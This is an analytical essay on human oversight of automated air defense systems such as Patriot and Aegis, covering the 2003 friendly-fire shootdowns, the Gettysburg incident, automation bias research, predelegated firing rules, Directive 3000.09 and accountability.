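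Independent evidence of a mistake may be the hardest thing for a crew to get. In 2003, matching reports and a missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the Patriot software's labels, but they probably added little independent evidence. On Gettysburg, the watch did not know that its IFF had failed.

When Patriot is in automatic mode, the time its crew has to stop a mistaken engagement depends on the operator override time before launch and the missile's flight time after it. Both can be just seconds long.

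### General Vane's question

Major General Vane asked in an email how to make a crew vigilant at the right moment when the work is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." His email led to an Army Research Laboratory study that became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. The laboratory's staff spent most of the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry papers, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate.

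According to Hawley, Vane wanted to know how Patriot units had reached the point where incidents like the two shootdowns were almost inevitable. He did not want another reconstruction of the shootdowns themselves. He was troubled by operators' "lack of vigilance" and by what he called their "absolute trust in automation."

The project traced both problems to decisions made years before the war. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, but had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train them. Hawley therefore warned against putting too much blame on the operators.

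In October 2004 the researchers gave Vane two main recommendations. The Army should redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the software, really made the firing decisions, and it should develop crews with much more expertise. A month later the Defense Science Board also called for more of a "man-in-the-loop" approach and for training with "unbriefed surprises".

The project's explanation is plausible, but the researchers worked backward from two shootdowns, so they could not measure how much each cause contributed. Hawley's long-standing opposition to automatic mode may also have influenced what he looked for.

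### Loss of vigilance

Psychologists have long studied the problem of boredom that Vane complained about. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour if little is happening on it. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that vigilance usually starts to decline within 15 minutes, and as early as eight minutes in especially demanding tasks. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which people's detection of targets fell by 15 percent over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

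An air defense watch lasts much longer than that, so these results are worrying. However, people in laboratory tasks usually have to spot a rare signal without help, whereas Patriot displays a symbol when it classifies a track as a missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol but did not recognize that it was wrong.

Lost vigilance probably does more harm before the alarm than after it. An operator whose attention has drifted may not know that a jet was descending toward the airfield a minute ago, and has to judge the new symbol without that information.

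### Getting back into the loop

Researchers call this wider understanding situation awareness. It consists of perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. An operator who has let the computer handle the tracks may have to regain that awareness in the middle of an engagement, which is how Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic."

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured how long people take to step in when automation fails. They had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The students' tasks included finding aircraft that would pass too close to each other and changing the altitude of one.

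For half of the students, the software only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, it moved the aircraft by itself. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

The students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer than those with the less automated version to resolve the conflicts the software missed, but there was no significant difference in how many they caught.

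Twelve seconds could be most or all of the time a Patriot crew has. But the figure can't be applied directly to Patriot, because the participants were students who had to notice that the software had failed to act. In automatic mode, a crew instead has to stop something the system is about to do, and a countdown on the screen may be easier to notice than a missing warning.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they were feeling, on a scale from 1 to 10. Students were 1.4 times less likely to catch a miss for each point their fatigue rose above their own average, and 1.75 times less likely for each point their workload did. This is a concern for air defense, where a crew may go from hours of boredom to more tracks than it can handle.

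Students were more likely to catch a miss when they trusted the software more than they usually did, perhaps because they had learned where it tended to fail. An earlier experiment by the same team had found that rising trust made people slower to step in, but the new one did not reproduce that result. Telling crews to trust the system less may therefore not make them better supervisors.

### Over-trust

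Psychologists call relying on automation more than is warranted "automation bias". It is hard to prevent partly because people rarely see a reliable system fail. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment on military trainees. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft in each image as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

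The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. For the subset of these rounds where the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians.

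This does not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets also got 77 percent of the practice images right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but people who choose West Point may differ from civilians in other ways that affect how they take advice.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system without question, so the same habit could have led them to accept its mistakes.

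A more basic difference is that the cadets made up their own minds before they saw the advice, while a Patriot operator usually sees the software's label first. The experiment also tested whether people followed bad advice. It could not test whether they would fail to stop a bad action, the main danger in automatic mode.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which people decided whether to use deadly force and then heard a robot's opinion. The advice was random, and following it reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to change their minds about civilian allies than about enemies, which suggests that they somewhat resisted advice to kill. An air defense crew that believes a missile is heading for it might resist less.

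Time pressure can make automation harder to oversee, but people react to it differently. In a driving simulator study, *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), some people with too little time followed the automation more closely, while others became overly cautious. One participant recalled having "no time to think but to press what I hear." In another experiment, summarized in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people were more likely to adjust far enough from a wrong AI prediction when they had more time.

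### Skill decay

A crew also needs the skill to recognize an error and take over. Hawley and colleagues point out that pilots who rely too heavily on automatic flight controls can lose proficiency. They suggest regular simulator practice as a remedy but acknowledge that it can't prepare people for unforeseen faults. They also repeat an older worry that automated systems were "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills.

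A Patriot crew that spends its time in automatic mode gets little practice at deciding when to fire, so the worry that its skills will fade seems reasonable. But Hawley and colleagues report no measurements of how fast air defense operators lose their skills, and the evidence for this obstacle is weaker than for the others.

The better field evidence concerns skills that crews had never acquired. From the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006, the laboratory's researchers watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems of 2003. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the unit completed its training events, but that individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. The paper describes only one unit and does not say how far it fell short. Still, the unit was preparing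 to test software that mattered a great deal to the Army, two years after an inquiry had criticized Patriot training.

People in the air defense community told the researchers that the entry-level certification for Patriot crews was really a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares thought that becoming an entry-level expert would take at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. At 40 hours a week, a ten-week course like the one Ukrainian soldiers took at Fort Sill provides 400 hours. The 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb for complex activities and wasn't measured on Patriot crews, but even half that many hours would be about six times what the course provides.

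### A thousand hostile tracks

Even a skilled crew will sometimes veto a shot at a real threat. As an invented example, suppose the software declares 1,000 tracks hostile, of which 990 are real threats and 10 are friendly aircraft. The crew vetoes half of the shots at friendly aircraft and 2 percent of the shots at real threats.

| | Friendly aircraft | Real threats |
|---|---|---|
| Declared hostile | 10 | 990 |
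| Vetoed by the crew | 5 | About 20 |
| Fired on | 5 | About 970 |

The crew saves five friendly aircraft and lets about 20 real threats through. It correctly identifies 98 percent of the real threats, but there are so many of them that four out of five vetoes are mistakes.

Whether this crew does more good than harm depends on what the 20 threats would have hit. Its vetoes were well worth it if the threats were drones heading for empty desert, but they may have led to far more deaths than they prevented if the threats were ballistic missiles heading for a city. Bertuccelli estimated that a missile nobody engages could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. The missile estimate is close to the worst case, but the worst case for an aircraft would be an airliner with hundreds of people on board.

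The result also depends on how many of the tracks are friendly. In 2003, two of the 11 tracks that US Patriot units engaged were friendly, equivalent to about 180 out of 1,000. With that mix, the same crew would save 90 friendly aircraft and let about 16 threats through. A veto is therefore most valuable when there are many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles, and the same crew could do more harm than good in a large missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby.

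Telling the crew to be more suspicious changes both numbers. With the original 10 friendly aircraft, here is how it compares with two other crews:

| | Wrong calls vetoed | Right calls vetoed | Friendly aircraft saved | Threats let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original crew | 50% | 2% | 5 | About 20 |
| More suspicious crew | 80% | 10% | 8 | 99 |
| Crew better at telling them apart | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | About 5 |

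The suspicious crew saves three more aircraft but lets 79 more threats through. The last crew does better on both counts because it has better evidence or more skill, not because it is warier. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of how people use AI advice. In the model, accepting more of the AI's advice improves the results when the AI is more accurate than the person. The software in the example is right 99 percent of the time, so a crew needs strong grounds to overrule it.

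### Why under-trust also kills

Hawley recognizes that too much distrust of the automation is dangerous. In a saturation attack, operators who supervise it "too closely" and do not give it the freedom it needs could be overwhelmed, and the missiles they fail to engage would kill people on the ground.

People can also keep distrusting automation after the reason for their distrust is gone. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment in which trust recovered slowly after automation failed. The day after it shot down the F/A-18, the battery was right to hold its fire at the false missiles on its screen, but the same caution could have let a real missile through if one had been among them.

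The frequency of under-trust is harder to estimate. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure appears to include people who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it would greatly overstate distrust.

Bertuccelli was struck that Patriot crews did the opposite and kept using automatic mode even though they knew about false targets on their displays. He conjectured that they feared missing a real missile. If he was right, those crews may have been making roughly the trade-off shown in the first table, without knowing how many of the tracks were friendly.

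### Hawley's "dangerous middle ground"

Hawley's main conclusion after 35 years with Patriot is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He argues that the Army can say a person is in control even if that person is little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley describes the present state of automation as a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase from the design researcher Donald Norman. The software still needs human supervision, but people don't supervise it well enough to step in reliably when it fails. Hawley and Mares describe a related Catch-22 in which designers automate a task because the computer does it better, then ask a person to notice when the computer is wrong. Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone supervising the system.

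The shootdown of the F/A-18 fits this description well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably did order the shot, but even that crew added little to the software's decision.

Still, the claim is too strong as a general rule. The officers who reportedly checked the flight data and spared the other F/A-18 that night had more time, but they belonged to the same battalion, and nothing suggests that they were much better trained than the rest of it.

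Hawley's claim is also too narrow because time matters at least as much as training. When a crew has only a few seconds and the software's picture of the situation, as Dmytro's crew sometimes did in Ukraine, its supervision adds little, even if it is very well trained.

### Can supervision be made to work?

Hawley and Mares were more hopeful in 2007 than Hawley was ten years later. They thought better design and training could make the risks of supervision more manageable, though never remove them. Their case for training rests on how experts make fast decisions. Experts recognize a pattern from experience, remember what worked before, and quickly imagine how it would work this time, instead of listing and comparing options. This can take seconds, so it suits air defense better than careful analysis does.

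Recognition can also go wrong, as when the Vincennes crew mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking F-14. Hawley and Mares therefore wanted crews to master ordinary air battles first and then train on ambiguous ones, with an instructor explaining what they had missed and why. They warned that a scenario loses its value after about three uses, because trainees recognize it and start to play it like a game. Adding a scenario that recreates the 2003 incidents to the old course would not be enough, because the next surprise will probably be different.

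The Navy reached similar conclusions in more than ten years of research after the Vincennes shootdown. It found that good decisions depend on situation awareness, which depends on technical and tactical expertise, and that Aegis crews must train as teams to handle unfamiliar situations. Gettysburg's crew had little training with the rest of its strike group, so its failure is better evidence of what happens when a fleet neglects this advice than of whether the advice works.

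Some experimental evidence suggests that expertise protects people from over-trust. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". But other research has found complacency in experts too, and an expert with time to review a case is in a much better position to catch a mistake than a Patriot operator watching a countdown.

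Hawley and colleagues recommend displays that give clear feedback about what the system is doing and why. A warning that an aircraft is climbing, or that a track is moving too slowly for a ballistic missile, would give an operator a specific reason to doubt the label. The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues offers indirect support, since people stepped in faster when the software pointed out problems and left the action to them. However, they also raised more false alarms, which in air defense could mean more mistaken vetoes.

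Selective automation would let the computer act alone only where people can't keep up. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which automation that could be adjusted during the task worked better than a fixed division of labor. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a design that would hand tasks back to controllers when their vigilance dropped. This approach might keep a Patriot crew alert through a quiet night, but during a missile attack it would give them more work when they could least handle it.

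Using automatic mode only for ballistic missiles is a simpler version of the same idea, though it still relies on the software to distinguish the missiles from aircraft.

Hawley accepts highly automated air defense under certain conditions. Crews must learn from experience when to trust the system and must practice on hard cases. Developers must also test their designs with skilled operators early enough to make changes, which he says the Pentagon's way of buying weapons makes difficult. He cites air traffic control centers and nuclear submarines as organizations that do dangerous work reliably, but in 2017 he did not think Patriot units had reached that standard.

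The evidence that better supervision helps is strongest where a crew has a minute or more and a second source of information, as it often may with aircraft, and weakest for ballistic missiles that leave only seconds. There appears to be no public study of how often trained Patriot or Aegis crews overrule the system correctly or wrongly. The services could measure this in their simulators by having the software mislabel some friendly aircraft as threats, then counting how many of those aircraft the crew saves and how many real threats the crew lets through.

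## Does writing the rules in advance count as human control?

If a crew has only seconds to stop a shot, people must exercise most of their control earlier, when they decide which tracks the system may fire at. Scharre and Captain Galluch think an Aegis captain who predelegates firing authority carefully enough stays in control even when the ship fires by itself. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two international relations researchers, think human control of air defense systems has become meaningless in some situations. Much of the disagreement is about when people must exercise control.

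### The case for the captain's rule

Galluch describes a doctrine statement as an order that the captain gives in advance, so the computer applies a decision that a person has already made. The crew tests the rule on site, the captain leaves it off until a fight is likely, and the crew can still stop a shot.

The best argument that writing the rules in advance counts as human control is that people can make better decisions early. A captain preparing for a deployment has months, a review board and intelligence reports. On Vincennes, Rogers had less than four minutes to decide, while a gun was jammed and a sailor was calling out the wrong altitude. Carney's captain sometimes had nine seconds. Approving a shot by hand in nine seconds may involve less human judgment than writing a careful rule a month earlier.

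Scharre contrasts Aegis with Patriot in 2003, whose rules reflected its designers' intent. The Tornado case supports him. The British board of inquiry wanted the missile criteria narrowed to Iraq's weapons, which is the kind of local adjustment an Aegis review board is supposed to make before the ship sails. The Patriot crew could choose which places to defend, but it relied on criteria that others had written for identifying missiles.

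The difference is one of degree, because an Aegis captain also depends on designers. A captain can write a rule about cruise missiles, but engineers wrote the software that helps determine whether a track is a cruise missile.

Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, put a similar view in general terms. Work was deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, and proposed seven principles for using such weapons in combat:

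1. A responsible human chain of command must guide and oversee any use.
2. Only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill someone. Activating a system that selects its own targets is such a decision.
3. People can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorizes or operates the system must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.
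5. Once a person has begun the sequence, the system may finish it without further oversight, within authorized limits of place and time.
6. An engagement involves enough human judgment if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Keeping a person in or on the loop is then optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a system is misbehaving, and must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

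Under the second and sixth principles, a captain who activates an Auto-Special rule during a missile raid has exercised human judgment over every shot that follows. The fourth principle is harder to satisfy because it requires the captain to know enough about aircraft that may not have appeared yet.

Work defends the sixth principle with the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so approving every attack would take 40 operators. This is a good argument against requiring a person at every step, but Auto-Special differs because a captain who activates a saturation package may be authorizing fire at tracks that nobody has seen, whereas whoever drops the bomb has chosen a particular group of vehicles.

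The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) makes the same distinction. It counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a "specific target group", but not a general class of targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or groups an operator has selected, and autonomous if it selects its own targets after activation, even if an operator can override it. Work also classifies Aegis and Patriot as autonomous when they fire automatically, and stresses that crews can quickly take back control, especially when friendly aircraft are nearby.

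### The case that control has become meaningless

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air defense systems from around the world and examines four cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. Two are the Vincennes shootdown and Patriot's friendly fire. The others are Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020 with a Tor system.

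*Meaning-less Human Control* describes human control as "meaningless" in two senses. First, at the moment of firing, the system is too fast and the task too complex for operators to deliberate. Second, designers have handed one task after another to the machine over decades, so "human control" now refers to less than it once did. Operators have gone from actively controlling the system to watching it, and the paper calls their remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex".

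Bode and Watts also argue that this practice lowers the standard of human control for other weapons. At least 89 militaries use air defense systems, and the way they operate them has created an unspoken norm about how little an operator needs to do. Since 2014, diplomats at the United Nations have discussed whether a treaty on autonomous weapons should require meaningful human control. If governments already accept Patriot and Aegis as adequately controlled, they may write that low standard into the treaty.

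Bode and Watts think control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinize the system's choices and abort an engagement. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown met none of these conditions, except perhaps the ability to abort. The tactical director apparently did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic. Nobody involved realized that a friendly jet was where the incoming missile seemed to be, and the batteries fired before anyone could open the extra track data.

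The argument is weaker for Vincennes, whose computers had the correct data. Delegating tasks to software does not explain why sailors reported a climbing airliner as descending, although Bode and Watts are right that the crew faced impossible demands.

All four cases studied ended in disaster, so they can show how control fails but not how often it fails. A fair estimate of that rate would have to include cases where control worked, such as the night when officers in another Patriot battery checked the flight data and did not fire at the second F/A-18.

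The standard of human control has also risen at times. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the Army has since stopped using automatic mode. Bode and Watts acknowledge that militaries have made some tactical changes but see no fundamental reassessment. Their point mostly stands if the Army has given up automatic fire only against aircraft, but giving it up against ballistic missiles too would be a fairly fundamental reassessment.

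Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, as opposed to control at earlier stages such as research and development. A captain's rule falls between the two. The captain writes it for a particular sea and enemy, and may activate it only when missiles are already on the way. At that moment the captain could understand the system and the situation, but could not scrutinize each track the system then fires at. Bode and Watts find this lack of scrutiny unacceptable, while Work accepts it.

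### Can a captain foresee the tracks?

Testing on site gives a captain real evidence about what a rule will catch, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a crew runs a rule for ten days with the firing key at red, sees 300 tracks a day, and finds that no harmless track meets the conditions. These numbers are invented. When something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a standard approximation gives an upper limit for how often it happens:

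*upper limit, with 95 percent confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 3,000 harmless tracks, the rule could still catch up to one in 1,000. What that means depends mostly on how long the captain leaves the rule on:

| How long the rule is active | New tracks in that time | Harmless tracks caught, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more days | 3,000 | 3 |
| One day | 300 | 0.3 |
| Ten minutes | About 2 | About 0.002 |

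Switching the rule on only when the ship needs it seems to be the most valuable of the safeguards Galluch describes. Patriot practice in 2003 differed most on this point, because the software ran for long periods with few targets, which gave it a lot of time to make a mistake.

Air traffic in a battle will not resemble the traffic during the test, although the calculation assumes it will. In a raid, fighters take off in a hurry, fly unplanned routes, come back damaged or lose their transponders. Ten minutes of a raid could be more dangerous than a whole day of peacetime traffic. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, commanders gave some of the returning strike jets a new mission, which surprised the cruiser's captain. If he had tested a rule the day before, it would have been applied that night to aircraft flying in ways the test had not covered.

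LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles by itself for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried that it might attack the wrong target, especially over a larger area or a longer time. The invented Aegis rule described earlier covers a 60-degree sector out to 20 nautical miles, or about 277 square miles.

An Aegis ship has a crew that can intervene, whereas LOCAAS would have needed a data link for human intervention, which the Pentagon considered costly and vulnerable. But the safety of a broad rule then depends on the crew's ability to stop a shot, which is weakest when they have only seconds to act. A captain can foresee usual traffic well enough to write a useful rule, but the unusual friendly aircraft that most need protection are much harder to anticipate.

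### Is the Navy's way safer?

The two systems look very different when set side by side:

| | Aegis, as Galluch describes it | Patriot, as the inquiries and Hawley describe 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the conditions for automatic fire | The captain, advised by a review board | Largely the designers; crews and headquarters could adjust areas, priorities and restrictions |
| What automatic fire covered | Whatever each rule specifies | In some batteries, every track the software classified as a ballistic missile |
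| When it was on | When the captain expected a fight | For much of the war |
| What crews learned about the software | To test how their rules behave | To trust it "without question" |
| Friendly aircraft hit by automatic fire | None publicly known | One F/A-18 |

The comparison favors Aegis, but the evidence on Aegis is the Navy's description of good practice, while the evidence on Patriot comes from the Army's investigation of its own failures. In 2002, before those failures, a Patriot instructor might have given a visitor an equally reassuring demonstration. No Aegis ship has been publicly confirmed to have fired in combat under Auto-Special, so the clean record in the last row may only mean that crews rarely use the mode.

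Scharre made his comparison in 2018, six years before the Gettysburg shootdown. The captain probably ordered the shots, so the shootdown doesn't directly test predelegation, but it weakens the claim that Navy crews are more skeptical of their equipment. According to Breaking Defense, investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Army investigators had made much the same criticism of Patriot crews 20 years earlier.

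The Gettysburg incident also shows how easily circumstances can limit the time for testing rules. Janes reports that the strike group had been in the Red Sea for only about a week, and that the cruiser had rejoined it about three days before the incident. That left little time to test the rules against local traffic, let alone against the group's own jets.

If Aegis really is safer than Patriot, the rank and experience of the people in charge are probably not the main reason. A 22-year-old lieutenant made the decision to fire a Patriot at the British Tornado, but Navy captains commanded Vincennes and Gettysburg when those Aegis cruisers shot down the wrong aircraft. Experience may help a captain more when writing a rule in advance than when deciding within a minute whether to fire.

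Writing the rules in advance has a better claim to count as human control, because an Aegis captain can write a narrow rule for one threat and require a person to approve shots at everything else. But even a narrow rule can lead the system to fire at the wrong target if its measurements are wrong. Such a rule would not necessarily have saved White's F/A-18, because the automatic setting of the Patriot battery that shot it down already seems to have been limited to ballistic missiles.

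Exposure to friendly aircraft probably explains more than either. The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait, White was returning to Kitty Hawk, and the jets that Gettysburg fired at were returning to the Truman. A returning aircraft flies toward the place the crew is defending, as an attacking missile does. Patriot batteries in 2003 were under the return routes of an air force flying more than a thousand sorties a day. An Aegis ship far from a carrier or an airfield may see few friendly jets, but Gettysburg was escorting a carrier that was recovering aircraft when it mistakenly fired.

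The engagement counts don't show whether Aegis or Patriot poses the greater risk to friendly aircraft. If none of Carney's 51 engagements was aimed at a friendly aircraft, as seems to be the case, then Carney and Gettysburg together fired at friendly aircraft in at most two of 53 engagements, or about 4 percent. Patriot's rate in 2003 was 18 percent. Both percentages depend heavily on how many real targets the enemy provides. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly flights within range of each ship and battery, which neither service has published.

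### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because their parts interact in complex ways that nobody fully anticipates and because the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. In such a system, several small faults will eventually combine. Adding safeguards can make matters worse because each one is another part that can interact with the others.

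Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and found organizations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. These high-reliability organizations train constantly, investigate small errors before they grow, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank, so that even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

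Applied to air defense, Perrow's theory predicts that even good crews will occasionally shoot down friendly aircraft, and that automatic fire makes this more likely because it removes slack. The F/A-18 case fits the theory closely. A false or misclassified track, launchers on standby, a battery in automatic mode and an ambiguous order combined to kill the pilot, though each was survivable on its own.

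High-reliability theory predicts that mistakes will cluster in units where people train too little or don't speak up. Gettysburg, which lacked both group training and "forceful backup", fits that well. But so many technical problems coincided that night that the incident also looks like a normal accident. Both theories can explain the case afterward, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them.

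Reliability in one part of an organization doesn't automatically spread to the rest. The carriers that impressed the Berkeley researchers launch and land aircraft all day, so their deck crews get constant practice with real feedback. No ship's crew gets that kind of practice at deciding whether an incoming track is a missile or a friendly jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the admiral overseeing the investigation wanted dozens of Navy units to receive its findings and change their practices. A high-reliability organization would do the same, but ideally after a near miss instead of waiting for an accident.

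Perrow also identified a dilemma that applies to predelegation. Tight coupling leaves no time to think, so responses must be planned centrally in advance, but complex interactions produce situations nobody could have planned for, so people on the spot must be free to improvise. An Auto-Special rule gives up improvisation in order to respond in time. This is sensible against 20 missiles over open sea, but a bad choice when the carrier's own jets are in the same airspace.

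### What Directive 3000.09 requires of people

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot.

Under U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, those who authorize, direct or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and operator training. The services must certify that operators have been trained and periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The console must clearly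 show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have reminded the Patriot tactical director in 2003 that readying a launcher would be enough to fire it.

The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the services field them. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they select only materiel as targets. Automatic fire against missiles by Aegis or Patriot fits that description. Aircraft also usually count as materiel in military usage, so the exemption might extend to fire against crewed aircraft. The exemption gives Bode and Watts some support because it turns a practice from the 1980s into an official exception, although the norm is hardly unspoken if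 the Pentagon publishes it.

The exemption depends on supervision. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that people can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Even if the abort switch works in time, a Patriot crew with a few seconds and no independent information may not be able to tell when to use it.

Officials do not always describe the directive accurately. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets with no further operator input. Robert Work had warned against misreading the 2012 version in the same way.

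The rules may already be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed on September 3, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control. It defines control as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a crew on the loop could have without approving any shot.

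Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order, warning that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire. He added that an enemy might trick a system into hitting friendly forces or civilians so that the host country would restrict or expel US forces. This is a weakness of fixed rules, because an enemy who works out the conditions could try to make a harmless aircraft appear to meet them. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he told NOTUS that it would be useful for Congress to put human decisions about force into law.

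A Senate committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't specify what such judgment involves. An Auto-Special rule would probably satisfy the requirement, as would an operator who presses ENGAGE without checking the target.

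### Who answered for the mistakes?

Investigators put most of the blame for the Gettysburg shootdown on the ship's captain, Justin Hodges, but the public evidence doesn't show that the Navy fired him. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Hodges finished his tour and left at a change-of-command ceremony on January 30, 2025. Several outlets wrote that the Navy "relieved" him that month, which can mean either that he was dismissed or that he handed over to the next captain.

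According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior Navy official said that all the operators involved had faced consequences, which could range from losing a watch qualification to proceedings under military law. The official saw no obligation to publish the results.

The Patriot tactical director's mistake killed a pilot, while the mistake on Gettysburg killed no one. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director, but Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. This may be partly because the director had done roughly what the Army taught and, by Hawley's account, had not meant to order a shot. The designers, the trainers, two batteries and a command post shared responsibility. Hodges, by contrast, had deliberately decided to engage, and Navy custom holds a ship's captain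 answerable for nearly everything.

Predelegation on the Aegis model would make the responsible person easier to identify. If an Auto-Special rule destroyed a friendly fighter, the captain would have approved its conditions and either activated it or authorized someone else in writing to do so. This would satisfy Work, who insists that responsibility stay with people, but it would not address Bode and Watts's concern about operators whom the system has unintentionally "set up to fail". A captain can be fully accountable for a shot that he only partly controlled. Investigators blamed Hodges more than anyone else, even though they accepted that some of the decisions that narrowed his options were beyond his control.
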